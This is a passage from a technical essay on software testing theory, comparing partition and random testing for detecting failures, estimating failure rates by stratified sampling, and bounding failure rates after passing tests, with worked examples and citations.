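Proportional sampling does at least as well as random testing in both cases, as the theorem requires. Even allocation does far better in case one and far worse in case two, where its 100 tests are about as effective as 36 random ones.

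The gain from proportional sampling differs greatly between the cases. In case one, a random tester would need about 131 tests to match the 100 proportional ones. In case two, the gain is almost nothing, with a probability of 0.4576 for proportional sampling and 0.4571 for random testing. When all the failure rates are small, the proof gives an approximate size for the gain:

log(1 − P_random) − log(1 − P_partition) ≈ (n/2) Σ w_i (θ_i − θ)²

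The sum is the variance of the failure rates, weighted by use. In case two the rates are 0.0087 and 0, so the variance is very small. Under proportional sampling, a partition that does not separate bad regions from good ones brings almost no benefit, but it does no harm.

### How much the guarantee can be worth

Whatever the partition, the detection probability of proportional sampling is at most 1/0.63, or about 1.58, times that of random testing. The probability of at least one failure cannot exceed the expected number of failures, which is nθ under both methods. Random testing already detects a failure with probability at least 0.63nθ when nθ is 1 or less, and at least 0.63 when nθ is greater.

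This limit matters most for rare failures. If a dangerous failure occurs once in a million uses, 100 proportional tests have at most one chance in 10,000 of producing it, and 100 random tests have almost the same chance. Under the guarantee, a trivial failure also counts the same as a disastrous one.

The guarantee also covers only the probability of finding at least one failure, not of finding several. In case one, the expected number of failures is 0.61 for both methods, but the probability of seeing two or more is 0.125 for random testing and 0.055 for proportional sampling. A random sample sometimes puts two or three tests in subdomain 4, while proportional sampling always puts one there, which is better for finding at least one failure. The extra failures found by random testing are less useful than they seem, since 82% of all failures in case one come from subdomain 4 and may have the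 same cause.

Boland, Singh and Cukic (2002), in *Stochastic orders in partition and random testing of software*, argue that testers usually want to find as many faults as they can in a reasonable time, so the full distribution of the number found is more informative than the chance of finding at least one. They give conditions under which partition testing finds a *stochastically greater* number, which in the usual sense means that it is at least as likely as random testing to exceed any given count. Proportional sampling cannot meet this standard unless the failure rates are all equal. It has the same expected number of failures as random testing, so a higher chance of at least one failure must come with a lower chance of several.

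### Whole numbers

Tests come in whole numbers, but n·w_i is often a fraction. Chan and colleagues give the example of two subdomains with 64 and 36 inputs and a budget of 10 tests. Proportional sampling would need 6.4 tests in the first and 3.6 in the second, so the tester must round to either 6 and 4 or 7 and 3. The better choice gives the spare test to the subdomain with the higher failure rate, but the tester may not know which one that is. The smallest budget that divides exactly in proportion to these sizes is 25 tests, split into 16 and 9.

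For the smallest subdomain to get a test under exact proportional sampling, the total number of tests, n, must be at least 1 divided by that subdomain's weight. The example needs 100 tests because subdomain 4 has a weight of 0.01. If a subdomain received one input in a million, n would have to be at least a million, and nearly all of those tests would go to other subdomains.

With fewer tests than this, the tester can only approximate the rule. Chen and colleagues recommend giving every subdomain one test, then giving each further test to whichever subdomain has the lowest sampling rate. With 20 tests in the four-subdomain example, the subdomains get 13, 4, 2 and 1 tests, compared with exact shares of 14, 4, 1.8 and 0.2. When there are few failing inputs, this allocation maximizes the expected number of failures in the worst case, where all the failing inputs lie in the subdomain with the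 lowest sampling rate. The tester can also stop early or continue past the planned total, and the allocation will still be the best in this sense for the number of tests run.

Approximation removes the strict guarantee but usually does little other harm. Chen and colleagues describe simulations of six rounding methods, with 40,000 allocations for each. About 99% of the allocations had a higher average detection probability than random testing over 100 arrangements of the failures. This average is weak evidence about the worst arrangement, which the guarantee is supposed to cover.

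### Splitting subdomains further

A tester who plans several tests in one subdomain can often improve the plan without learning anything about the program. Weyuker and Jeng suggest treating the subdomain as an input domain, dividing it into equal-sized pieces and running the same number of tests in each. By their theorem, this cannot lower the chance of finding a failure there. The pieces can also differ in size if the number of tests in each is proportional to its size, which is proportional sampling within the subdomain.

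The tester can repeat this until every piece has one test. If the original sampling was proportional, the resulting n pieces have equal weight. Subdomain 1 in the example has 70 tests and a weight of 0.70, so it would become 70 pieces of weight 0.01. In case two, if the failures are spread evenly over the pieces, the detection probability stays at 0.46. If they all lie in one piece, 61% of that piece's inputs fail and the probability rises to 0.61, which is nθ, the upper limit for n tests.

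Chen and colleagues report an experiment that applied this fully divided version to published programs with planted errors. It was about 7.5% more effective than random testing on average. The largest improvement was 27%, and the smallest was not statistically significant. These gains are within the theoretical limit of 58%, and they justify the extra work only when the domain is easy to divide.

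Splitting a subdomain carelessly can lower the chance of finding a failure. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2002) warn in *A Study on Input Domain Partitioning* that refinement in general may or may not help. Suppose that a subdomain fails on 10% of its inputs and gets two tests, which gives a 19% chance of finding a failure. If the tester splits it into pieces with 90% and 10% of the inputs, puts one test in each, and all the failures lie in the larger piece, the chance falls to 11% because half of the tests go to a piece with no failures.

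Even division works best when failing inputs lie close together. A related method, adaptive random testing, exploits the same pattern without a partition. For each test, the tester draws several random candidates and runs the one farthest from all earlier tests. Chen and colleagues report that this method found the first failure with markedly fewer tests than random testing in 9 of 12 published programs, up to 50% fewer. In the other three programs, the failing inputs were scattered and the method made no significant difference.

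### When failure rates are uncertain

Weyuker, Jeng, Chen and Yu treat the failure rates as fixed but unknown numbers and study the worst case. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, represents the tester's uncertainty by treating the rates as random variables, and compares the two methods on average. If the failure rates are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing is never worse than random testing on average, and its detection probability can be up to k times as high, where k is the number of subdomains.

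The reason is easiest to see with one test in each of k subdomains, all with expected failure rate μ. Averaged over the uncertainty in the failure rates, each test succeeds with probability 1 − μ. The rates are independent, so all k tests succeed with probability (1 − μ)^k. With k random tests, every test depends on the same overall failure rate θ, which is uncertain with mean μ. They all succeed with probability equal to the average of (1 − θ)^k, which is at least (1 − μ)^k because the function is convex (its graph bends upwards). This argument does not require the subdomains to have equal weights or the tests to be proportional.

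Suppose there are 25 subdomains, and each independently has a 1% chance of failing on every input and otherwise never fails. Suppose also that one subdomain gets nearly all the use. Partition testing, with one test in each subdomain, finds a failure with probability 1 − 0.99^25 = 0.22. With random testing, all 25 tests land in the heavily used subdomain, so the probability is 0.01. Partition testing is 22 times as likely to find a failure, and the factor approaches 25 as the 1% gets smaller.

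Like the partition that made partition testing 94 times worse in the earlier example, this one has one huge subdomain and many tiny ones. In that example, all the failures were in the huge subdomain, whereas Gutjahr's assumption makes each tiny subdomain just as likely to fail as the huge one. The assumption is reasonable if each subdomain uses its own piece of code, since a programmer can make a mistake in a rarely used feature as easily as in a popular one. It is much less reasonable if the tester has sliced off a few inputs that the program handles in the same way as the rest.

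Independence is also doubtful, because subdomains often share code. Gutjahr also found partition testing consistently better in a related model with dependent rates, and when he compared the expected number of faults found. Chen and colleagues conclude that partition testing is well founded when subdomains differ greatly in size and the program treats the inputs in each one alike. They add that assumptions about failure rates need care, since uncertainty about them can change the conclusion. Proportional sampling is the cautious choice, but a tester who finds the equal-expectation assumption convincing has reason to test small subdomains more heavily.

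### Is the guarantee worth having?

Simeon Ntafos, who had helped to start the debate in 1984, criticized proportional sampling in a 1998 conference paper. He argued that exact proportions can require an enormous number of tests. Random testing already gives proportional allocation on average, so enforcing exact proportions makes partition testing, the supposedly stronger method, more like random testing, and the two become alike as the number of tests grows. In his simulations, the two methods usually differed little. Going from 100 to 4,000 proportional tests raised the detection probability only from 93% to 99.95%, which he considered a small gain for so many extra tests. His 2001 article compared proportional partition testing with the two older methods.

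Chen and colleagues replied to the 1998 paper in their survey. They said they had claimed only that proportional sampling was safe when the tester knows nothing about the failures, not that it was the best way to allocate tests. They had also never proposed enlarging the budget to get exact proportions, since approximations were available. They attributed the small differences in the simulations to detection probabilities that were already close to 1, which left little room for improvement. They added that in safety-critical software, the difference between a 93% and a 99.95% chance of detecting a failure could matter a great deal. The chance of detecting none falls from 7% to 0.05%, a factor of 140.

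Chen and colleagues' reply on imitation is only partly convincing. They point out that a safe rule is useful because partition testing is not always the stronger method. They also argue that partition testing requires at least one test in every subdomain, and that a good partition with one subdomain full of failures will succeed under any allocation. But this advantage comes from the partition and holds for every allocation that covers all the subdomains, so it does not favour proportional sampling over an even allocation.

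Chen and colleagues defend their caution by arguing that testers need not worry about favourable situations, because almost any allocation will probably catch concentrated failures. Case one is a counterexample, since half of the inputs in subdomain 4 fail, yet proportional sampling misses every failure 45% of the time, while an even allocation almost never does. Hamlet and Taylor's hidden subdomains are a more extreme counterexample, where proportional sampling could improve on random testing by at most 58%, while one test in each subdomain could improve on random testing by a factor of hundreds.

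Ntafos is therefore right that the guarantee removes most of partition testing's possible advantage, and Chen and colleagues are right that without it partition testing may do much worse than random testing. Chen and colleagues recommend proportional sampling, or the nearest approximation, to testers who have no information about the failures. They advise testers who have a reason to prefer another allocation to use it, after checking that the reason is sound and accepting that the tests may be very ineffective if it is not.

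## When does partitioning improve an estimate of the failure rate?

Partitioning improves the estimate when some subdomains fail much more often than others. If the tester allocates tests in proportion to how often each subdomain is used, the estimate is at least as accurate as one from random testing, and the advantage grows as the subdomains' failure rates differ more. Other allocations can be far more accurate or far less, depending on where the failures are. With any allocation, wrong subdomain weights give a wrong estimate no matter how many tests the tester runs.

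### Two estimates and their variances

A random tester estimates the failure rate θ by the share of tests that fail, so one failure in 100 tests gives an estimate of 0.01. Another 100 tests would probably give a different estimate, but the average estimate over all possible samples is θ, so the estimate is *unbiased*. The *variance* of an estimate is its average squared distance from its mean. The square root of the variance, the *standard deviation*, is roughly the size of a typical error.

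Score a failing test as 1 and a passing test as 0. The score of one random test has a variance of θ(1 − θ), and averaging n independent tests divides this by n:

Var_random = θ(1 − θ)/n

A partition tester who sees f_i failures in the n_i tests of subdomain i estimates that subdomain's failure rate as f_i/n_i, and then weights the results by use:

estimate of θ = Σ w_i (f_i/n_i)

This estimate is also unbiased if every subdomain gets at least one test and the tester draws inputs within each subdomain as users would. Its variance is

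Var_partition = Σ w_i² θ_i(1 − θ_i)/n_i

Under proportional sampling n_i equals n·w_i, which cancels one of the two factors of w_i:

Var_proportional = (1/n) Σ w_i θ_i(1 − θ_i)

Multiplying out the brackets makes the two methods easy to compare. For random testing, n times the variance is θ − θ². For proportional sampling it is θ − Σ w_i θ_i², because Σ w_i θ_i is θ. The difference, Σ w_i θ_i² − θ², is the variance of the failure rates weighted by use, so

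Var_random − Var_proportional = Σ w_i (θ_i − θ)²/n

The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only when every subdomain has the same failure rate. The same sum gave the approximate gain in detection under proportional sampling.

Random testing has this extra variance because chance decides how many tests land in each subdomain. If too many land in a subdomain with a high failure rate, the estimate comes out too high. Proportional sampling sets these numbers in advance, so only the choice of inputs within each subdomain is random.

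Survey statisticians call this method *stratified sampling*. *Determining the Minimal Software Reliability Test Effort by Stratified Sampling* (Li and Luo, 2013) applies it to software and treats the traditional way of generating reliability tests as simple random sampling.

Homogeneity matters more for estimation than for detection. In a homogeneous subdomain, θ_i(1 − θ_i) is zero, so a single test gives its exact failure rate, although the tester cannot tell from that test that the subdomain is homogeneous. A subdomain in which every input succeeds never helps to find a failure, but it helps an estimate because it adds no variance.

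### The four subdomains again

These are the standard deviations of the estimate in the example with four subdomains and 100 tests. The true failure rate is 0.0061 in both cases.

| Allocation of 100 tests | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0078 | 0.0078 |
| Proportional (70, 20, 9, 1) | 0.0060 | 0.0078 |
| Even (25 in each subdomain) | 0.0024 | 0.0130 |

With 100 random tests, the typical error of the estimate is larger than the failure rate θ. More than half the time, the tester sees no failure and estimates θ as zero.

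In case one, proportional sampling reduces the variance by about 40%. Subdomain 4 receives only 1% of use but accounts for 70% of the remaining variance, because its one test adds either 0.01 or nothing to the estimate, while its true contribution is 0.005. Even allocation runs 25 tests in subdomain 4 instead of one. It runs 45 fewer tests in subdomain 1, but this doesn't increase the variance because subdomain 1 never fails.

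In case two all the failures are in subdomain 1, so losing those 45 tests matters. Each failure among the remaining 25 adds 0.70/25 = 0.028 to the estimate, more than four times the true rate. About 80% of the time the tester sees no failures and reports zero.

The variance formula shows that partition testing does no worse than random testing if every subdomain that contains failures gets at least its proportional number of tests. Subdomains without failures can get fewer. Allocating tests evenly meets this condition in case one but not in case two. Chen and colleagues report that Hierons and Wiper (1997) also derived conditions under which a functional partition, one based on what the program is supposed to do, gives a better estimate of the operational failure rate than random testing. Conditions that involve the failure rates, including the one above, are hard to check before testing.

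### The best allocation and why testers can't use it

Write s_i for √(θ_i(1 − θ_i)), the standard deviation of a single test in subdomain i. One more test in subdomain i lowers the variance of the estimate by about w_i² s_i²/n_i². If this reduction were larger in one subdomain than in another, the tester could improve the estimate by moving a test between them. At the best allocation the reductions are therefore equal, which makes n_i proportional to w_i s_i:

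n_i = n · w_i s_i / Σ w_j s_j

This rule is *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It reduces the variance to (Σ w_i s_i)²/n. When failures are rare, s_i is close to √θ_i, so the rule gives a subdomain that fails 100 times as often as another about ten times as many tests per unit of weight.

In case one, Neyman allocation puts 0, 31, 44 and 25 tests in the four subdomains, and the standard deviation falls to 0.0020. In case two it puts all 100 tests in subdomain 1, and the standard deviation is 0.0065. The next table gives the approximate number of tests each method needs to reach a standard deviation of 0.001.

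| Allocation | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6,060 | 6,050 |
| Proportional | 3,590 | 6,040 |
| Even | 580 | 16,900 |
| Neyman | 410 | 4,230 |

But s_i depends on θ_i, which the tester is trying to find out. A tester who expects case one but is in case two runs no tests in subdomain 1, sees no failures and estimates θ as zero. The reverse mistake has the same result. Repeating the tests doesn't expose either error, because the estimate is zero every time.

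A tester with no information might assume that s_i is the same in every cell. Neyman allocation then becomes proportional sampling, which is a second reason, besides the detection theorem, to use proportional sampling by default.

Testers could also estimate s_i from a small pilot. Suppose they run 10 pilot tests in each of the four subdomains and allocate the other 60 afterwards. In case one, there is about a 90% chance that the pilot finds no failures in subdomains 2 and 3. Their estimated s_i is then zero, so the formula allocates all 60 tests to subdomain 4, and the estimate omits the 0.0011 that subdomains 2 and 3 contribute to θ. In case two, there is a 92% chance that the pilot finds no failures in any subdomain, and the formula then gives no allocation at all. Assuming some minimum failure rate for every subdomain avoids both problems but moves the allocation back towards proportional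 sampling.

Adaptive methods update the allocation of samples as results come in. *Near-Exponential Savings for Mean Estimation with Active Learning* (2025) analyses an adaptive upper-confidence-bound algorithm for groups fixed in advance. Algorithms of this type favour options that could still prove important given the data so far. The algorithm's error is at most of the order of the average within-group variance divided by the number of samples, up to logarithmic factors, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case in classical settings. Because such guarantees describe how error shrinks as samples accumulate, they are less informative for a tester with 100 tests and a failure rate below 1%, who may not see enough failures to adapt to.

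### The Bell Labs comparison

The 1998 comparison by Nair and colleagues, who worked at Bell Labs, AT&T Laboratories and the University of Michigan, disputed the view that partition testing is inefficient. They also gave a way to express the power of any set of partition tests as a single failure rate, which Chen and colleagues later used:

ρ = 1 − Π (1 − θ_i)^(n_i/n)

Partition testing is as likely to find a failure as random testing would be on a program with failure rate ρ. It is therefore better than random testing at finding failures when ρ is greater than the tested program's actual failure rate θ, and worse when ρ is smaller.

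In the example, even allocation gives a ρ of 0.16 in case one and 0.0022 in case two, while proportional sampling gives 0.0080 and 0.0061. ρ is a good measure of how well a set of tests finds failures, but it measures reliability poorly, because the failure rate users see, θ, is 0.0061 in all four situations. A tester who ran 25 tests in each subdomain and mistook ρ for θ would think the system fails 26 times as often as it does in case one, and a little over a third as often in case two.

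The variance results support Nair and colleagues in part. Proportional sampling never needs more tests than random testing for the same accuracy, and in case one it needs about 40% fewer. But a partition alone does not make testing efficient. In case two, even allocation needs nearly three times as many tests as random testing. Nair and colleagues' use of experimental design to create partitions bears on the harder practical problem of finding subdomains whose failure rates differ.

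### Grouping recorded runs

Andy Podgurski and colleagues approached that problem by using the program's behaviour to define the subdomains. In their 1999 article, *Estimation of Software Reliability by Stratified Sampling*, they took recorded runs of a program in actual use, each with an execution profile showing what the code did, and used cluster analysis to group runs with similar profiles. They then sampled runs from each cluster and checked by hand whether the program had behaved correctly. Their experiments suggested that this could considerably reduce the work of estimating reliability.

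The method suits programs without an automatic oracle, where running the program takes little effort and judging its output takes a lot. It also solves the problem of the weights, because a cluster's weight is its share of the recorded runs. Suppose 10,000 recorded runs form clusters that match case one, with 7,000, 2,000, 900 and 100 runs. Checking 25 runs from each cluster gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.0024. Matching that by checking runs at random would require about 1,040 of them.

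The saving depends on failing runs having unusual profiles. The faulty triangle program takes the same branch whenever A equals B, so clustering by branch would put all its failures in one group. If the sides are drawn uniformly from 1 to 100, 99% of the runs in that group fail. If a fault produced wrong values along the same path as right ones, the profiles would not distinguish failing runs from correct ones, and the clusters would be no better than arbitrary groups.

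Dickinson, Leon and Podgurski (2001), in *Finding failures by cluster analysis of execution profiles*, tested clustering as a way to find failures rather than to estimate their rate. They compared several ways of choosing which runs to check, each combining a sampling strategy with a measure of similarity between profiles. The clustering procedures found failures more effectively than simple random sampling. This fits the detection results, in which partition testing does better when failures are concentrated in subdomains that get more than their proportional share of tests.

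### When some failures cost more

An estimate of θ counts every failure equally. Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos (1993), in *On some reliability estimation problems in random and partition testing*, extended the reliability model of Thayer, Lipow and Nelson to include the cost of errors. If a failure in subdomain i costs c_i, the expected cost per use is

Σ c_i w_i θ_i

They compared random and partition testing by the upper confidence bound on this cost-weighted performance. This bound is calculated from the test results by a method that gives a value below the truth only with a small stated probability, such as 5%. For the same number of tests, a smaller upper bound is stronger evidence that the cost is low.

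According to Chen and colleagues, Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos showed that when no test fails, the best allocation makes n_i proportional to c_i w_i. Undetected failures could lie in any subdomain, and they would be most costly where c_i w_i / n_i is largest. This allocation makes that ratio equal everywhere, so no subdomain is worse than the others. If all the costs are equal, the rule becomes proportional sampling.

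Suppose a failure in subdomain 4 costs 100 times as much as a failure elsewhere. The rule then gives the four subdomains 35, 10, 5 and 50 tests, so half the budget goes to inputs that make up 1% of use. Unlike Neyman allocation, this rule doesn't require knowing the failure rates. Costs and weights depend on the users and their circumstances, and a tester can at least try to measure them before testing.

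In a 1995 article that Chen and colleagues summarise, Gutjahr also studied costs and gave a method for choosing the allocation that yields an unbiased estimate of failure cost with the smallest possible variance. If every failure in a subdomain costs the same, the argument for Neyman allocation implies that n_i should be proportional to c_i w_i s_i, so the allocation again depends on the unknown failure rates. This rule differs from the one that gives the strongest guarantee when all tests pass because its purpose is to make the estimate as precise as possible.

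### Improving reliability and measuring it

Li and Malaiya (1994), in *On input profile selection for software testing*, analysed how the best distribution of test inputs depends on the planned testing effort and on how easy the faults are to detect. When little testing is planned, they advise testing only the most heavily used parts of the input domain. For software that must be extremely reliable, they prefer spreading tests uniformly across the parts. Measuring reliability in use accurately requires the operational profile.

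The best way to divide tests among subdomains depends on the budget. Suppose each of the four subdomains contains one fault, each test there has a 5% chance of exposing it, and developers repair it once it is exposed. After n_i tests in each subdomain i, the expected remaining failure rate is Σ w_i × 0.05 × 0.95^(n_i). If each test goes where it lowers this sum most, the first 25 all go to subdomain 1. A budget of 100 is split 55, 30, 15 and 0, and subdomain 4 gets its first test only after about 184 tests. A budget of 4,000 is split almost evenly, into 1,037, 1,012, 997 and 954. By then the faults in the popular subdomains are almost certainly gone, and the remaining risk is in the rare ones.

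The model assumes that all faults are equally easy to expose, which is not true of real faults. The general pattern is still plausible, and it agrees with an argument that Chen et al. cite from Voas et al. (1996). Voas et al. argued that testers should also examine inputs that rarely occur in normal operation, because software may otherwise behave badly when something unusual happens.

When developers repair a fault during such testing, they change the program, so failures found before the repair no longer count towards an estimate for the repaired version. The tester needs new results to measure its reliability.

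### When the weights are wrong

All these estimates use the weights, and because operational profiles are hard to obtain, a tester can easily get them wrong.

Suppose the tester uses weights v_i when the true weights are w_i. The estimate then averages Σ v_i θ_i instead of θ, and the error is

bias = Σ (v_i − w_i) θ_i

Both sets of weights add up to 1, so subtracting θ from every θ_i doesn't change the sum:

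bias = Σ (v_i − w_i)(θ_i − θ)

Wrong weights therefore do no harm if all the subdomains have the same failure rate. They do the most harm when failure rates differ widely, which is also when partitioning is most useful.

Return to case one and suppose that users have started to visit subdomain 4 twice as often, so the true weights are 0.69, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.02. The true failure rate is now

θ = 0.20 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0111

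A tester who still uses the old weights gets an average estimate of 0.0061, which is 45% too low, because one weight is off by one percentage point. In case two, the same shift changes θ only from 0.0061 to 0.0060. Even in case one, moving ten percentage points of use from subdomain 1 to subdomain 2 would raise θ by only 0.0001, because their failure rates are almost the same. Testers should therefore be most careful with the weights of the subdomains they suspect of failing often, even if those weights are tiny.

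More tests don't reduce this error. The table compares the old-weight estimate under even allocation with random testing on inputs that reflect current use. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, which includes both bias and variance.

| Number of tests | Random testing, current use | Even allocation, old weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0105 | 0.0056 |
| 416 | 0.0051 | 0.0051 |
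| 1,000 | 0.0033 | 0.0051 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 |

With 100 tests, the partition is still more accurate despite its wrong weights, because the estimate from random testing varies so much. The two are equally accurate at about 416 tests. With more tests, random testing keeps improving, while the partition estimate stays about 0.005 too low.

Random testing avoids this bias only when its inputs come from current use, because a random sample from the old profile would give an estimate with the same bias.

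A tester can often measure the weights with little effort, because sorting an input into a subdomain doesn't require judging whether the output is correct. If the weights come from a log of N randomly chosen inputs, they add about Σ w_i (θ_i − θ)²/N to the variance of the estimate. Proportional sampling reduces the variance of random testing by the same expression, but with the number of tests in place of N.

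In the original case one, a log of 10,000 inputs raises the standard deviation of the even allocation only from 0.0024 to 0.0025. A log of 100 inputs raises it to about 0.0056, which removes most of the advantage over random testing. A larger log reduces chance errors in the weights, but it cannot correct for changes in use after the log ends.

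## What does a test without failures show?

When every test passes, the estimated failure rate is zero, which is almost certainly too low. The tester can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were above this bound, at least one test would probably have failed. With random testing, the bound depends only on the number of tests. With partition testing, it also depends on how the tests are divided among the cells, and it is never lower than the random-testing bound for the same number of tests.

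### The bound for random tests

A program with failure rate θ passes n random tests with probability (1 − θ)^n. The tester picks a small number α, such as 0.05, and rules out every failure rate for which this probability is below α. The highest failure rate left satisfies (1 − θ)^n = α, so

θ ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

This is an upper confidence bound with confidence 1 − α. When it is small, it is close to ln(1/α)/n, which is about 3/n for 95% confidence and 4.6/n for 99%. After 100 passing tests, the 95% bound is 0.030.

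The probability that this program's failure rate is below 0.030 also depends on how plausible high failure rates were before the tests, so it need not be 95%.

Hamlet and Taylor use the bound to show how little ordinary testing establishes. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 4.6 million passing tests drawn from the operational profile. At one minute per output, a person would need about 37 working years to judge the results. One passing test in each of 100 subdomains gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25 (the formula gives 1 in 22 at 99% confidence and 1 in 26 at 98%).

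That comparison treats the 100 partitioned tests as if they were 100 random ones, which overstates the evidence they provide unless the subdomains have equal weights. If one subdomain receives half of all use, its single passing test gives very little evidence about that half, and the 99% bound rises to about 0.5.

Testing can support less ambitious claims. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes the testing of the computer-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. Assessors ran 5,000 simulated demands (events that should make the system act) to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 demands. Supporting that claim at 99% confidence takes 4,603 demands without a failure.

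The bound assumes that the tests follow actual use, that they are independent and that the tester notices every failure. Bishop and Povyakalo explain why a reactor protection system suits these assumptions. It resets after each shutdown, so one test does not affect the next. The correct response to every simulated incident is to shut the reactor down. If a test fails, the developers correct the software and restart the count from zero.

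### The bound for partitioned tests

With a partition, the unknown is a whole list of failure rates, one for each subdomain. If the list is θ_1, θ_2 and so on, all the tests pass with probability Π (1 − θ_i)^(n_i). The tester rules out every list for which this is below α. The bound is the highest overall failure rate among the remaining lists:

maximise Σ w_i θ_i subject to Π (1 − θ_i)^(n_i) ≥ α

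Under proportional sampling, n_i = n·w_i, and taking logarithms turns the constraint into

Σ w_i log(1 − θ_i) ≥ (log α)/n

The left-hand side is at most log(1 − θ) by the concavity argument behind the detection guarantee, so log(1 − θ) ≥ (log α)/n. Rearranging gives θ ≤ 1 − α^(1/n), which is exactly the random-testing bound.

No way of dividing n tests among the subdomains gives an upper confidence bound on the overall failure rate below 1 − α^(1/n). If every subdomain has this failure rate, all n tests pass with probability α however the tester divides them, so a test without failures cannot rule out this rate at confidence level 1 − α.

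Every disproportionate allocation gives a higher bound. Under such an allocation, some subdomain A has fewer tests per unit of weight than some subdomain B. If we start from equal failure rates, we can raise A's rate slightly and lower B's just enough to keep the chance of passing at α. The rise in A's rate adds more to θ than the reduction in B's takes away, because A has fewer tests for its weight. The tests cannot rule out the new failure rates either, so the bound is higher.

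A shortcut gives the approximate size of the penalty. When the failure rates are small, the constraint is close to Σ n_i θ_i ≤ ln(1/α). Each unit of failure rate in subdomain i uses up n_i of this limit and adds w_i to θ, so the worst program has all its failures where w_i/n_i is largest. Bishop and Povyakalo show that

θ ≤ ln(1/α) × max(w_i/n_i)

always holds, though it can be too cautious. It is a good approximation if the subdomain with the largest ratio has plenty of tests. With too few, about three at 95% confidence or five at 99%, the formula would need a failure rate above 1 in that subdomain. The best allocation under this formula equalises the ratios, which is the rule that Tsoukalas and colleagues reached for failures of equal cost.

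### The four subdomains without failures

In the example with weights 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, an even allocation puts 25 tests in each subdomain. The ratio w_i/n_i is largest in subdomain 1, so the worst program fails only there. It passes all 25 tests there with probability 0.05 if its failure rate in that subdomain is 1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 0.113. Multiplying by the subdomain's weight gives a bound of 0.70 × 0.113 = 0.079 on the overall failure rate.

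The table gives the exact 95% bound after 100 passing tests. The last two rows are the allocations that give the most accurate estimate of θ in case two and case one, respectively.

| Allocation of 100 passing tests | 95% upper bound on θ |
|---|---|
| Random, or proportional (70, 20, 9, 1) | 0.030 |
| Weighted towards a costly subdomain 4 (35, 10, 5, 50) | 0.058 |
| Even (25 in each) | 0.079 |
| Best estimate in case two (100, 0, 0, 0) | 0.32 |
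| Best estimate in case one (0, 31, 44, 25) | 0.72 |

Every input in an untested subdomain might fail, so the bound must include the subdomain's whole weight. The allocation that estimates case one most accurately leaves 70% of use untested, so it is useless as evidence unless the tester already knows that subdomain 1 never fails.

With even allocation, only about 36 of the 100 tests support the bound. Bishop and Povyakalo call these the "relevant" tests. Subdomain 1 gets 25 tests, the same number it would get if 36 tests were allocated proportionally, and most of the tests in the other subdomains are surplus.

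Surplus tests still rule out particular programs. Under even allocation, the program in case one would almost certainly fail a test, so a tester who sees no failures can rule it out. The same program often passes under proportional sampling. The bound doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the worst program that the tests don't rule out. A tester who worries mainly about subdomain 4 would learn more from the even allocation, despite its higher bound.

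The bound also does not improve when a subdomain is homogeneous, because passing tests cannot show that it is. Only a proof can show that, and a proof that covers a whole subdomain changes the calculation.

### When use shifts away from the tests

Tests allocated in proportion to use no longer match it if the pattern of use changes. Bishop and Povyakalo work through a case with five classes of demand and 3,000 passing tests, divided 234, 540, 6, 720 and 1,500. If use matches these proportions, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is 0.0010. If the third class's share of use then rises from 0.002 to 0.102, at the expense of the fifth, the bound rises to 0.040, because only six tests cover about a tenth of use.

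Extra tests in rare subdomains protect against this. If a subdomain's weight might exceed its expected value by Δ, the tester adds N·Δ tests there, where N is the original total. Here, adding 300 tests to the third class limits the increase in the bound to a factor of 2.3 instead of 40. Adding 300 tests to every class increases the total by half and keeps the original bound valid as long as no class's weight shifts by more than 0.1.

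When a system has many rare classes, guarding against a rise in their weights can take relatively few tests. Bishop and Povyakalo consider 50 very infrequent classes with a minimum of five tests in each. This adds at most 250 tests to the roughly 4,600 already needed to claim one failure in 1,000 at 99% confidence. The protection is modest, since five extra tests in 4,600 cover a rise in a class's weight of only about 0.001.

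Some formulas for this problem give bounds that are too low. Bishop and Povyakalo criticise a 2013 proposal by W. Ehrenberger, which in effect uses ln(1/α) × Σ w_i²/n_i. For the shifted five-class example, it gives 0.006 instead of the true 0.040. (They print 0.002, which seems to leave out the factor ln(1/α).) In the four-subdomain example with 25 tests each, it gives 0.064 instead of 0.079. The sum averages over the subdomains, much as the variance of an estimate does, but a bound has to allow for all the failures being in the worst subdomain.

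Bishop and Povyakalo extend their formula to pieces of code, which overlap because one run executes many of them. They replace w_i with the average number of times a run executes piece i, and n_i with the number of times the tests execute it. The bound still holds, because counting failures in different pieces separately can only overstate how often a run fails.

### Asking for no defect anywhere

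Dick Hamlet doubted that the operational profile was the right basis for judging software. His *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (1985) distinguishes a program that is unlikely to fail in use from one that is probably correct. Programs often consist of many special cases written under different circumstances, so good behaviour in a popular feature is weak evidence that a rarely used one works.

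Inputs also reach the inner parts of a program unevenly. Hamlet compares this to using a magnet to sample the colours of balls in an urn. If the balls are polished steel and brass, the magnet draws only the silver-coloured steel ones, however many times the tester tries.

He based an alternative on the learning theory that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. Valiant considered random draws from a collection containing many kinds of object, and asked how likely the collection is to contain a kind that has not yet been drawn. In testing, each draw is one execution of the program, and the kind not yet drawn is a failure.

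Hamlet and Taylor corrected and extended the theory in 1990. Suppose there are K kinds of successful execution and that failures make up a fraction p of all executions. As long as no failure has appeared, the next draw has at least a probability p of being something new. But N draws without a failure can contain at most K kinds, which means at most K − 1 new kinds after the first. The probability of such a run is therefore at most

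Σ C(N, s) p^s (1 − p)^(N − s), summed from s = 0 to K − 1

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s of the N draws. The tester increases N until this sum falls to α. With K = 1 it reduces to (1 − p)^N, and the result is the ordinary random-testing bound. More kinds require more tests. For p equal to one in a million and 99% confidence, N is about 5 million when K is 1, 19 million when K is 10 and 120 million when K is 100.

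A partition with L subdomains changes the requirement. Let h be the largest acceptable probability that a failure is hiding anywhere in the program. If each subdomain has a probability p of hiding one, and they are independent, all L are free of failures with probability (1 − p)^L. This has to equal 1 − h, so each subdomain must meet

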